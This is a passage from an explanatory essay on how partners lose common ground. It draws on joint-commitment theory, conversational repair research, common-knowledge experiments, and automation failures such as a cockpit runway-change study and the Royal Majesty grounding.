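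So the drivers need to agree not only on who leads but also that neither will leave without saying so. Levesque and colleagues expect the follower in a true convoy to signal when he knows his way, and the leader to assume, without such a signal, that the follower is still behind him. The leader is again inferring from silence, but now the inference rests on a promise to speak. It is sound as long as both keep the promise, but it also makes an unannounced exit harder to suspect.

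### The duty to tell

Under Levesque and colleagues' definition of a joint commitment, a partner who privately concludes that the shared goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant may stop pursuing it, but must then aim to make this mutually believed. Cohen and Levesque (1991) write in *Teamwork*, the paper from which Klein and colleagues took their convoy example, that this extra effort lets partners share the work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

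A pair's commitment can't be defined simply by treating the pair as one person. An individual committed to a goal keeps it until he believes that it is achieved or impossible, so a pair would have to keep theirs until they mutually believed one of these things. But if one partner alone discovers that the goal is impossible, he has to drop it at once, before they mutually believe it. The definition would then imply that the pair were never committed, because they didn't keep the goal for as long as it requires. Ending the commitment as soon as the partners stop mutually believing that the goal is achievable doesn't work either, because any uncertainty about a partner would then end the agreement.

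The working definition asks less of each partner. Let *p* be the goal and *q* the reason for pursuing it. Partner *x* has a *weak achievement goal* if one of the following is true:

| What *x* believes | What *x* wants | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is not yet true | *p* to come about | ¬BEL(*x*, *p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) |
| *p* is achieved | Both to mutually believe that it is achieved | BEL(*x*, *p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB *p*) |
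| *p* will never be true | Both to mutually believe that it never will be | BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB □¬*p*) |
| *q* no longer holds | Both to mutually believe that it no longer holds | BEL(*x*, ¬*q*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB ¬*q*) |

BEL stands for belief, MB for mutual belief, ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "from now on". The 1990 definition has only the first three rows. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, give the version with the fourth, in a paper on messages between software agents. Two partners then have a *joint persistent goal* if:

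- they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both of them want it to become true;
- until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, that it is impossible or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a weak achievement goal.

For Alice and Bob, *p* is that she has led him until he knows his way, and *q* might be that he wants to sleep at home. If a friend phones and offers Bob a bed, *q* is no longer true. He can then stop following Alice, but he is obliged to signal to her that he is stopping.

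### Why the duty outlasts the commitment

Suppose instead that Alice realises she doesn't know the way. She can't go on aiming at something she thinks impossible, so she drops the goal. The joint commitment ends too, because it requires both partners to be individually committed. But under the last condition of the definition, Alice must still have a weak achievement goal until the two mutually believe that the goal is finished, and Bob has heard nothing. Since she believes that *p* will never be true, she can have a weak achievement goal only by wanting the two of them to mutually believe this, and she must go on wanting it until they do.

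Bob also has a duty to keep following, even if he suspects that Alice is lost, until they settle the matter. Levesque and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but they argue that Bob can count on Alice to tell him if he is wasting his time. They add that if partners quit whenever they grew suspicious, the joint work would collapse, much as two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma both end up worse off when each chooses what is best for himself.

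One message isn't always enough to end a team, either. Smith and Cohen show that after one partner reports that the job is done and the other believes him, both can drop the goal, but they still have to establish mutual belief that it is done. If Bob flashes his lights to tell Alice that he knows the way from here, it would help if she honked back, because otherwise he can't tell whether she saw them.

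Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, accepts these ideas but doesn't see what the formalism adds to the ordinary understanding of acting together, and he finds it too distant from working systems. The first complaint is fair for anyone who only wants to know how to behave in a convoy, since drivers don't need formal logic to know they should tell each other before turning off. But the formal work shows that a plausible definition of commitment fails if it leaves out the duty to tell one's partner. As for the second complaint, other researchers had already put the theory to practical use.

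### What telling costs

Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, rebuilt programs that flew helicopters in a simulator for military training. The earlier programs followed coordination plans written for particular situations, and they failed in unforeseen ones. In one case the company commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In the new system, called STEAM, a pilot program normally ends a team activity by telling its teammates, so that they don't wait for a commander who has gone.

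The duty to tell one's partners doesn't help when the one who drops out can't communicate. In another failure Tambe describes, a scout helicopter crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Levesque and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually. They note that *q* can include an expiry date, so that both partners know in advance when the commitment will lapse. Tambe's programs instead monitor for signs that a team-mate can no longer do its part, such as its destruction, and look for another to take over.

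Messages also take time, and radio traffic can be dangerous near an enemy. Tambe therefore compares the cost of a message, *C*c, with the expected cost of leaving it out. If τ is the probability that the team-mates don't already know the news, and *C*mt is the penalty if they end the activity out of step, a program should send the message when:

τ × *C*mt > *C*c

In good visibility, pilots who reach a waypoint don't announce it, because their team-mates can probably see this and little goes wrong if they miss it. They do announce enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because the consequences would be serious if they hadn't.

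The rule depends on a good estimate of τ, so the breakdown can return if the estimate is wrong. Tambe's programs rely on the assumption that team-mates in the same place can see the same things. Ana assumed roughly the same when she thought Ben had overheard the guest at table two. To use invented numbers, suppose that phoning Bob would take Alice 1 unit of effort, and that losing him would be as bad as spending 100 units. She should call if there is more than a 1% chance that he missed her wave. If she puts the chance at 0.5%, she won't call. If it is really 20%, the expected loss from not calling is 20 units.

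### How soon a withdrawal shows

Klein and colleagues compare four activities, some of which expose a silent withdrawal almost at once. In a relay race, everyone can see when a runner who has given up doesn't take the baton. In a conversation, people signal that they are still taking part by accepting their turns, showing what they have understood, repairing misunderstandings and looking interested. When they stop, the speaker can infer that they have lost interest, though polite nodding may hide it for a while.

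Drivers reveal that they have abandoned the compact when they tailgate, cut in too soon after overtaking or fail to signal. Good faith is harder to verify, because drivers who keep the compact reveal only that there is "nothing unusual". Cohen and Levesque don't count ordinary traffic as teamwork, even though signs and rules coordinate the drivers, so the duty to tell partners that they describe wouldn't apply to a stranger who turns off the road. Klein and colleagues still expect him to signal, because the drivers behind need to predict what he will do.

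American football is the hardest of the four to judge. Coaches and players communicate by telephone, speech and display, and many of these exchanges are hidden from the other coaches and players, so it can be difficult to know who is still following the plan.

Klein and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how closely partners depend on each other. The centre passes the ball back to the quarterback to start a play, so a lapse by either is likely to show immediately. The two offensive tackles play on opposite sides of the line and depend on each other much less, so one could abandon the plan without spoiling the other's work. A partner's withdrawal becomes noticeable when someone needs something from him and doesn't get it. Co-authors who exchange sentences all day will notice within hours, but if they have only agreed to swap chapters in March, they may not find out before then.

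Dependence can also be unequal. Bob needs to see Alice's car constantly, so he will quickly notice if it disappears. Alice doesn't need Bob's car to find her way, so she could drive for miles without noticing that he has gone. Even when partners depend closely on each other, one may notice a failure without knowing its cause. A runner who misses the baton may have given up or fumbled.

### Whether this is the same breakdown

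Alice's wave fits the four steps because she thought Bob knew she had finished. Klein and colleagues don't require such a belief for defection, only that the others still believe the compact is in force. The partner who left may know that he hasn't told them.

Michael and Butterfill, in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, discuss a case of this kind by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Ned and Olive set out to hike to the top of a hill. Ned soon realises this is too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive until they are at least halfway up. On the way they meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says they intend to reach the top.

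Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is correct, because Ned can't cancel a shared intention on his own. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of joint action, replies that "once Ned has changed his mind they no longer have a shared intention". Levesque and colleagues' definition falls between these views. Ned's change of mind ends the joint commitment, as Bratman would expect, but he still has to tell Olive about it.

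Michael and Butterfill tested whether other people share Gilbert's view. They gave each of 92 people one of three stories and asked for ratings on a five-point scale. Participants largely agreed that "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill" was accurate when neither hiker had changed plans (average 4.56). They mostly disagreed when both hikers had secretly decided to stop (2.43), and gave a similar rating when the two were climbing separately (2.86). Ratings of whether the hikers had a commitment followed the same pattern, but ratings of obligation did not differ reliably between the stories.

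These results count against Gilbert's claim that ordinary people see the shared intention as surviving, but they don't settle Ned's original case. In the experiment Olive had also given up, so participants may have rejected her statement because it misreported her own plans. Michael and Butterfill also describe a 2021 study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, whose participants seemed to think that a partner should give notice before leaving but needn't ask permission, which is close to the duty to tell. Guido Löhr objected that the researchers asked whether people "should" give notice but whether they "have to" ask permission, and this difference could explain some of the result.

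Ned isn't Party A, because he knows that Olive doesn't know he has withdrawn, and her failure to ask doesn't convince him otherwise. Olive draws a false conclusion from silence, but she is mistaken about what Ned intends, not about what he knows. As in the breakdown, silence misleads a partner, but the first and last steps are missing. Ned is more like the embarrassed cook who hides his ignorance, since either could end the misunderstanding by speaking up.

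Defection therefore covers different kinds of cases, and the duty to tell helps with only some of them. In Levesque and colleagues' theorems, a partner has this duty when they believe that the goal is finished and that this is not yet mutually believed. Ned meets both conditions, so reminding him of his duty could make him speak. After her wave, Alice meets only the first, because she thinks she has already told Bob. If reminded, she would think she had already done her duty.

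## How the gap is found and repaired

People in Alice's position can discover their mistake only if they check without suspecting a problem, or if the other person says or does something that reveals it. Klein and colleagues list six activities that teams use to support their common ground. The restaurant example shows which of these can reveal a gap that neither partner suspects.

| Activity | What Ana might do | Can it catch an unsuspected gap? |
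|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Go through the bookings with Ben at five o'clock and agree how to announce changes | Yes, if they also cover what each thinks the other knows |
| Sustaining | Read out the allergies again at seven, just to be sure | Yes |
| Updating | Tell Ben about something that happened while he was out of the room | Only if she realises that he missed it |
| Monitoring | Watch how Ben's work is going | Yes, if a cook who didn't know would work differently |
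| Detecting anomalies | Notice almonds on a plate for table six | Yes, on the same condition |
| Repairing | Tell Ben about the allergy so that he remakes the dish | No, because someone has to find the gap first |

Ana didn't tell Ben about the guest at table two because she thought he had overheard. Updating would have worked only if Ana had a rule of announcing every allergy to the kitchen, whether or not she thought Ben knew. Klein and colleagues similarly describe sustaining as clarifications and reminders that people add just to be sure or to let others challenge an assumption. If A wrongly believes that B knows X, a reminder about X will seem unnecessary to A, so A has to be willing to give it anyway.

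Some things are easier to monitor than others. A waiting relay runner can see that his team-mate is tiring and start more slowly to take the baton sooner. A colleague's knowledge usually shows only when he says or does something that depends on it.

### Repair in conversation

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, use *repair* for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *Preference for Self Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, distinguish starting a repair from carrying it out. When Barbara asked "have a car?", she started a repair and Alan completed it. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks found that speakers mostly repair their own talk. They call this a "preference", a technical term for how people organise turns in conversation, not what speakers want. Clark and Brennan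 point out that self-repair also saves effort, since a repair started by a listener usually takes extra turns.

Repairs that listeners start are still very common. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in twelve languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners relied on the same three methods:

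- an open request, such as "Huh?", which signals trouble without saying where it is;
- a restricted request, such as "Who?", which asks about one part of what the speaker said;
- a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", which proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

Listeners asked for repair in the most specific way they could, although "Huh?" would have left more of the work to the speaker. Open requests like "Huh?" made up an estimated 39% of repairs in good conditions and 78% when there was noise. Repairs also took little effort, since the request and the answer together were on average no longer than the remark they fixed.

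The listener had noticed something wrong in all 2,053 cases, so the frequency of repair shows how well people handle the problems they notice, not how many they miss. Restricted offers come closest to helping with the breakdown. From "Huh?" the speaker learns only that there is a problem, but from "She had a boy?" he also learns what the listener thinks he said.

### When the reply exposes the mistake

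A speaker can also discover a misunderstanding that the listener hasn't noticed. The listener's reply shows how he understood the original remark, and the speaker can then correct him. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls this correction *third position repair*, because it follows the misunderstood remark and the reply to it.

One of his recordings comes from a civil defence headquarters. The press officer, Annie, asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. He begins pointing out shelters, and she tells him that she means the roads. Zebrach says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds, starts again with the roads.

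Zebrach asked no questions because he thought he knew what Annie meant. If he had nodded and promised her a list, neither of them would have discovered the mistake until she read it. But his answer was about shelters, which revealed the mistake at once.

Schegloff finds it striking that speakers recognise these misunderstandings so readily. Annie had only the roads in mind, yet she immediately saw how Zebrach had taken her question. Schegloff notes that speakers occasionally miss them.

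The correction can come much later. A teenager calling a radio programme says young people in the suburbs don't usually rob to get the things they take. He and the host talk for another page and a half of the transcript before the host mentions "the kid who robs a store". The caller then explains that he means vandalism, such as breaking school windows, not serious crime. The host may have had the wrong idea all along, but until then nothing he said had revealed it.

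Sometimes the listener discovers the mistake, in what Schegloff calls *fourth position repair*. In one example, Colonel Lehroff, the director of civil defence, telephones the home of the man who runs the municipal truck yard and asks for Phil. The manager's son, who is also called Phil, answers and says yes. Lehroff asks whether there have been any requests for trucks, and the son replies, "Oh you want my daddy." He had misunderstood the call from the start, and realized it only when Lehroff asked him something he couldn't be expected to know.

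This suggests another way out of the breakdown, in which B realises from A's behaviour that A is counting on him for something. Schegloff has only a handful of these cases and advises caution about them. He thinks they are rare because people have already repaired most trouble by then. But many misunderstandings may last longer and never surface, so a transcript wouldn't reveal them. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* describes a rare case in which trouble outlasted all the usual opportunities for repair, and a participant explained it only after the exchange was apparently over.

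Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, suggests asking whether a reply would make just as much sense if the earlier remark had never been made. If so, it is weak evidence that the listener understood. If it makes sense only as a response to that remark, like a short answer to a question, Traum counts it as very strong evidence. In the breakdown, B's behaviour is weak evidence by this test, because he mostly carries on with work that would look the same whether or not he had X. The test would count the first officer's "No" in the simulated fuel leak as very strong evidence, since it made sense only as an answer to the captain's question, but he had misunderstood the question.

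### Questions that separate two pictures

The captain asked "Are you having any trouble?" to find out whether the leak was real. An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on what he thought the answer "No" meant.

Suppose the captain puts the chance of a real leak at 30%. He assumes that the first officer would say "No" 95% of the time if there were no leak, but only 10% of the time if there were one. After hearing "No", he calculates:

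P(leak, given "No") = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 4%

The first officer, however, thinks the captain is asking whether he can cope. A competent pilot can usually cope with this much imbalance, so suppose he would say "No" 90% of the time even if there were a leak. The correct calculation is then:

P(leak, given "No") = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.935 ≈ 29%

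The answer should hardly have changed the captain's mind, but he has almost ruled out a leak.

The first officer said afterwards that the captain should have asked whether the aircraft was imbalanced. Suppose the first officer would answer "No" to that question 5% of the time if there were a leak and 95% of the time if there weren't.

| Question | Chance of "No" with a leak | Chance of "No" without a leak | Chance of a leak after "No" | Chance of a leak after "Yes" |
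|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any trouble?", as the captain meant it | 10% | 95% | 4% | 89% |
| "Any trouble?", as the first officer took it | 90% | 95% | 29% | 46% |
| "Is it out of balance?" | 5% | 95% | 2% | 89% |

The captain's question about "trouble" would have worked almost as well as the question about balance if the first officer had understood it as the captain meant it. But what counts as "trouble" depends on what a person expects. The first officer assumed that everyone knew about the leak, so he didn't see the extra work of flying a lopsided aircraft as news. He could have reported whether the aircraft was out of balance without knowing why the captain was asking.

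A good question is therefore one that B would answer differently depending on whether he has X, even if he misunderstands why A is asking. "Any questions?" fails in the restaurant because Ben has none either way. "Do you know about table six?" isn't much better, because he may say yes, meaning only that he knows there are four people at eight o'clock. If Ana asks what he is making for table six, he might say almond tart, which would reveal the gap.

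Another advantage of the last question is that Ana might have a reason unrelated to the allergy to ask what Ben is cooking. The captain already doubted that there was a leak and wanted to settle it, but Ana has no doubt that Ben knows about the allergy, so it wouldn't occur to her to ask him about it.

### Reporting back and explaining the purpose

Klein and colleagues consider whether people could reveal gaps earlier by reporting how they had understood a message. Veronica might have told Gary that she had received his request for help and had sent Dave the presentation file named "Scotland", which might have led Gary to ask about the other materials. But they doubt that this would work in general, because Veronica would probably have given such detail only if she was unsure, and then she would simply have asked. They think Gary could best have avoided the problem by explaining his purpose,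 which was for Dave to run the same programme in Vienna that Gary had run in Scotland. They reason from the case and do not test either method.

Their objection applies to people who report back only when they are unsure, but people also report back out of habit. Clark and Brennan describe a study of British calls to directory enquiries in which customers repeated the number over 70% of the time. It seems unlikely that most of them thought they had misheard. A team can also make reporting back a rule, so that Veronica would do it even when she saw no need.

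The rule would not be enough if Veronica merely repeated Gary's words. If she had said, "I'll send Dave the presentation," Gary would have heard his own word and given it his own meaning. Clark and Edward Schaefer ranked verbatim repetition as the strongest evidence that a listener has understood. Traum disagrees, arguing that the listener should usually show what he took the speaker to mean, because he may repeat words he doesn't understand. Repetition is good enough for a telephone number, where only the digits matter. Here, Veronica needed to describe what she had sent, and Gary needed to notice that something was missing.

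Reporting back also can't help when there was no message. Ana never told Ben about the guest at table two, so he had nothing to report back.

Explaining the purpose deals with B's unawareness more directly, because it gives him something to compare his work with. If Veronica had known that Dave was to run the whole session and that it included an exercise, she could have asked herself whether the slides were enough. The captain in the simulator could have said that a leak would make one wing lighter and asked the first officer whether the plane felt that way. This would have brought the first officer back into the discussion, which he had lost track of.

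But Dave already knew the purpose and still started filling the gaps himself. B may realize from the purpose that something is missing without realizing that A already has it.

Klein and colleagues' objection to reporting back also applies to their own suggestion of explaining the purpose of a request. Gary thought his request was clear, so he had no more reason to explain it than Veronica had to report back. People who explain their purpose only when a request seems unclear will leave it out when they wrongly think the request is clear, so explaining has to be a habit too. It is still probably the easier habit to rely on, because Gary could have explained his purpose in one sentence before Veronica started. A report works only if the sender gives enough detail and the recipient reads it carefully.

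### Why confirmation never ends in certainty

Even partners who confirm every message can't be completely certain of each other if messages sometimes get lost. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) illustrates this with two friends, Agnes and Bertram, climbing a mountain by different routes. They have agreed to camp at the top, or to meet at a hut at the base if the weather turns bad. Each is carrying half of the essential equipment, so neither wants to leave the other alone at the top.

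Agnes and Bertram both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither knows whether the other has seen it. Bertram texts Agnes to suggest the hut. The network is unreliable, so he asks her to confirm, and she does. He knows that she received his message, but she doesn't know whether he received her confirmation. If he didn't, he might go to the top to avoid leaving her there alone, and then she should go there too. He could confirm that he received it, but then he wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

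No number of messages is enough, as this argument shows:

1. Suppose that some number of delivered messages made it safe to go to the hut, and let *n* be the smallest such number.
2. Whoever sends message *n* can't be sure that it arrives.
3. So the sender has to allow for the possibility that only *n* − 1 messages arrived, and by step 1 that isn't enough.
4. The sender therefore goes to the top, which means that *n* messages weren't enough either.

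This is equivalent to the *coordinated attack problem*, in which two generals must attack at the same time but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The generals and the hikers lack *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one more level, so no finite number of messages is enough.

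This problem differs from the breakdown because Agnes and Bertram know what they are unsure about, while Party A is sure and wrong. A single informative confirmation from Ben would have corrected Ana's mistake. The proof rules out a guarantee, which people seldom need and can often get by other means. Bolander and colleagues mention shared sensory experience, eye contact and public rituals as ways people establish common knowledge. If Agnes and Bertram had seen the storm together, they would have had no messages to confirm.

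### The canteen experiments

Bolander and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference between common knowledge and a few levels of "I know that you know" by having 802 participants play a game called the Canteen Dilemma. In the game, two coworkers arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only his own arrival time. They would like to have coffee together in the canteen, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. They can't communicate before they choose.

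Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that his colleague came at either 8:40 or 9:00. A colleague who came at 9:00 will go to the office, so the canteen is risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 therefore has to worry that his colleague came at 8:50 and decided against the canteen. The same reasoning applies at 8:30 and every earlier time, so the only strategy that never separates the players is for both to always go to the office.

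Players started with a $10 bonus and lost some of it in each round, depending on where they both went and how certain they said they were. They each lost at least 1 cent if they met in the canteen and at least 2 cents if they both went to the office. Going to different places could cost $9.21. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80 after ten rounds.

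The 680 participants recruited online kept an average of $2.36, and only 46 of their 340 pairs had any money left after ten rounds. The other 122 participants, students at the Technical University of Denmark, played up to thirty rounds without real money and did somewhat better. Across the experiments, players went to the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. Almost half of the pairs with someone arriving at 8:50 ended up in different places. Players became less certain after losing money, but they didn't switch to the safe strategy.

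Bolander and colleagues call this the *curse of shared knowledge*. In their view, a few levels of shared knowledge feel like common knowledge, so people try to coordinate when it isn't safe. They acknowledge that some players may instead have seen the problem but not expected their partners to reason as they did.

The second explanation should be taken seriously, because the office is a safe choice only if the other player chooses it too. Suppose a player arrives at 8:40. His colleague arrived at either 8:30 or 8:50 and, at the observed rates, goes to the canteen about 90% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The player will therefore miss his colleague about 30% of the time if he chooses the canteen and 70% if he chooses the office. A player who had worked out the safe strategy would have lost more money by adopting it alone.

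The players' answers after the game are better evidence that they misunderstood the problem. The researchers asked them to imagine that they could have agreed in advance on a time when the canteen was safe. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that there was no such time, while about 75% chose a time from 8:30 to 8:50. In another question, 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. That result is weaker evidence, because in everyday speech "common knowledge" means something everybody knows.

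### What checking costs

Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding, which help explain why partners don't confirm everything. The speaker has to formulate and produce a message, and the listener has to receive and understand it. Both share the costs of starting an exchange, delays, poor timing, changing speakers, showing each other things, making mistakes and repairing them. According to their *principle of least collaborative effort*, people try to keep the total work for both partners low. A speaker may give a rough description and let the listener ask about it, because this takes less work overall than preparing a perfect one.

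The effort needed to confirm understanding and repair misunderstandings depends on the medium. Across a table, a listener can say "okay" at the right moment without interrupting. When two people are typing, the same word is harder to time and may interrupt what the other is writing. By e-mail, a repair that depends on the other person may take several messages. Partners who work at a distance therefore have reason to confirm less, although they also see less of each other's work.

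Checking can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. Klein and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt of aviation accidents in which air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist, and the pilots then left out critical steps. But Klein and colleagues warn against saving effort on signals, since coordination takes more work once partners have lost common ground. A gap that one sentence could close at the start may later require people to work out what went wrong and redo their work.

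The timing of a check matters as much as its wording. If Ana asks Ben what he is making for table six as he reaches for the ingredients, he can answer in two words and still change the dish. If she asks during the rush, she may make him forget another order. If she asks after the plate has left the kitchen, his answer may come too late.

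## The breakdown between people and conventional automation

Ana can find out what Ben doesn't know by asking him what he is making. A programmed machine can answer only the questions its designers provided for, and it reports a problem only if they wrote a check for it. Klein and colleagues think the breakdown will occur between people and automation unless designers take special measures to prevent it.

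### The change of runway

The paper's main example comes from a 2000 simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods of how experienced pilots work with cockpit automation. The automation is a computer that stores the planned route and can fly the aircraft along it.

A pilot is preparing to land. Air traffic control clears him for runway 24L and limits his altitude at several points during the descent. He enters these limits into the computer. Then equipment fails, and the controller moves him to the parallel runway, 24R. He changes the runway in the computer, which signals that it has accepted the change and begins to follow it. But the designers programmed the computer to delete the previous entry when a new one is made, so it also drops every altitude limit, although all of them still apply. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Unless the pilot notices and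 steps in, the aircraft will break the limits as it descends.

Klein and colleagues report that 4 of the 18 pilots "never understood or noticed" what the automation had done. Of the 14 who noticed at some point, 12 couldn't recover before the aircraft broke the limits, so only two pilots kept to their clearance. With so few pilots, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly 100%. It is also unclear from the wording how many of the four saw the indications disappear without understanding why.

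The pilot is Party A, the computer is in Party B's position, and X is the set of altitude limits. The pilot believes the computer still holds the limits, but it doesn't. Nothing in its program marks them as missing, so it never prompts the pilot for them, and the pilot, seeing no prompt, carries on.

The computer's response to the new runway makes this worse. Like Dave's truthful "yes" in the Viennese Waltz, it was accurate about one thing but falsely reassuring about another. A human co-pilot who accepted the change would have kept the altitude limits in mind, because both pilots would know that moving to a parallel runway didn't affect those limits. Klein and colleagues say that people often predict what a team-mate will do from how they themselves think, and that this usually fails with machines.

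The sign was also hard to notice because the pilot had to register that something was no longer there.

### The Royal Majesty

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had more than a day to notice their problem, while the pilots in the simulator had minutes. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), explains how the error went unnoticed.

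About an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart at its connection. The receiver could no longer calculate a position from satellites, so it switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. Dead reckoning doesn't allow for wind and current, and both were pushing the ship west-south-west.

The receiver signalled the change in four ways:

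- It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second.
- It showed the letters SOL and DR continuously on a screen about three inches high. SOL meant that it had no satellite solution, and DR meant dead reckoning.
- It marked the position data it sent to the autopilot as invalid.
- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one.

The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, so he probably couldn't hear the chirp. The autopilot's program didn't read the validity mark, so the autopilot kept steering as if the positions came from satellites.

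The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both estimates used the same speed and heading data, so they agreed almost exactly while the ship drifted. It drifted 17 miles in 33 hours, which is about half a knot, or 950 metres an hour. At that rate, a comparison with an accurate independent position would have set off the alarm in about 13 minutes.

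The ship also had Loran-C, an independent positioning system that uses radio stations on land, and it gave the correct position after the grounding. The autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and didn't compare the GPS and Loran-C positions. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the ship probably being more than ten miles off course by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

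The NTSB says that the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, although the times in its own account give slightly more than 33. During that time the officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, using coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the autopilot's display and added no new evidence. The same screen that gave the coordinates also showed SOL and DR. All the officers on watch testified that they hadn't seen the letters, though they knew what the letters meant.

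### The cues that didn't fit

In the last hours, evidence of the mistake came from outside the navigation system.

| Time on 10 June | Cue | Response of the officer on watch |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appeared where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He took it for that buoy without seeing it, because of glare on the water. It was probably a different buoy, at least 15 miles to the west |
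| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights | He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position far west of the lanes | No known reply |
| By 21:45 | The next buoy in the lanes hadn't appeared | He thought that the radar might have missed it, and told the master he had seen it |
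| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | He acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The officers explained away only two of these cues. The chief officer mistook another buoy for the one on the planned route, and the second officer, who took over at 20:00, blamed the radar rather than the ship's position for the missing one. He said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Klein and colleagues predict this of someone who interprets each new event on the assumption that his partner has X.

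The lights and the discoloured water are different, because there is no record that he explained them. He acknowledged what the lookouts told him, but this showed only that he had heard it.

The radio call shows that a false belief can also make a correct warning seem irrelevant. The NTSB couldn't establish whether the second officer heard it, but considered it reasonable that he didn't respond. The boat gave a position about 17 miles from where he thought he was, and the call didn't sound urgent.

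The master visited the bridge and telephoned it several times, and twice asked about the second buoy. The second officer knowingly gave him a false answer, so that part of the case is deception, not the breakdown. The chief officer's report of the first buoy was sincere, but he did not mention that he had seen it only on radar, and the master did not ask.

### Who was Party B

The officers, who believed the autopilot was using satellite positions, were Party A in the main breakdown. The autopilot was Party B, because it lacked those positions and had no working check that would reveal this. The GPS receiver doesn't fit as Party B because it detected the loss and signalled it, though the signal reached neither the officers nor the autopilot's program.

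The officers also had a good reason to take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the GPS was working. They had seen it fail before, in episodes they called "chopping", when something interfered with the signal or blocked the antenna's view of the satellites. Chopping made the map jump about on the radar display and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. So the officers had learned to expect obvious signs of bad GPS data, but on this voyage the data was bad and the alarm stayed quiet.

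Suppose, for illustration, that the GPS fails on 1 voyage in 100 and the officers think the alarm catches 99% of failures. After a voyage with no alarm, they would estimate the chance of an undetected failure at about 1 in 10,000. If half of all failures are of a kind the alarm can't detect, the correct figure is about 1 in 200. The officers' experience would support their estimate, because the failures they remembered would be the ones that had set off the alarm.

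The companies that made the equipment had a similar gap between them. Raytheon, which designed the receiver, assumed that any device using its positions would recognise data marked as invalid. STN Atlas, which designed the autopilot, assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, and that a failed receiver would send blank or frozen data or stop sending. During the ship's construction, STN Atlas learned that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but not that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning, and it had no reason to ask.

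These are close to the first three steps of the breakdown, with Raytheon's designers as Party A and STN Atlas's as Party B. The fourth step is doubtful, because nothing suggests that Raytheon's designers were waiting to hear from STN Atlas or drew any conclusion from its silence. STN Atlas was also not as helpless as Dave, because it claimed compatibility with the industry standard that defined the validity mark, and the NTSB concluded that it should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark.

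### What remains of the four steps

The pilot and the ship's officers held beliefs about their equipment, which had no beliefs about them, so the four steps change as follows.

| Step | Between two people | Between a person and a programmed machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A believes that B knows X | Survives: the person believes that the machine holds X |
| 2 | B lacks X and doesn't know that he should have it | Becomes a design fact: X is not in the machine's memory, and no working check reveals that it is missing |
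| 3 | B doesn't ask, because he is unaware | Becomes a design fact: the machine has no means of asking |
| 4 | A takes B's silence as confirmation | Survives: the person takes the machine's silence as confirmation |

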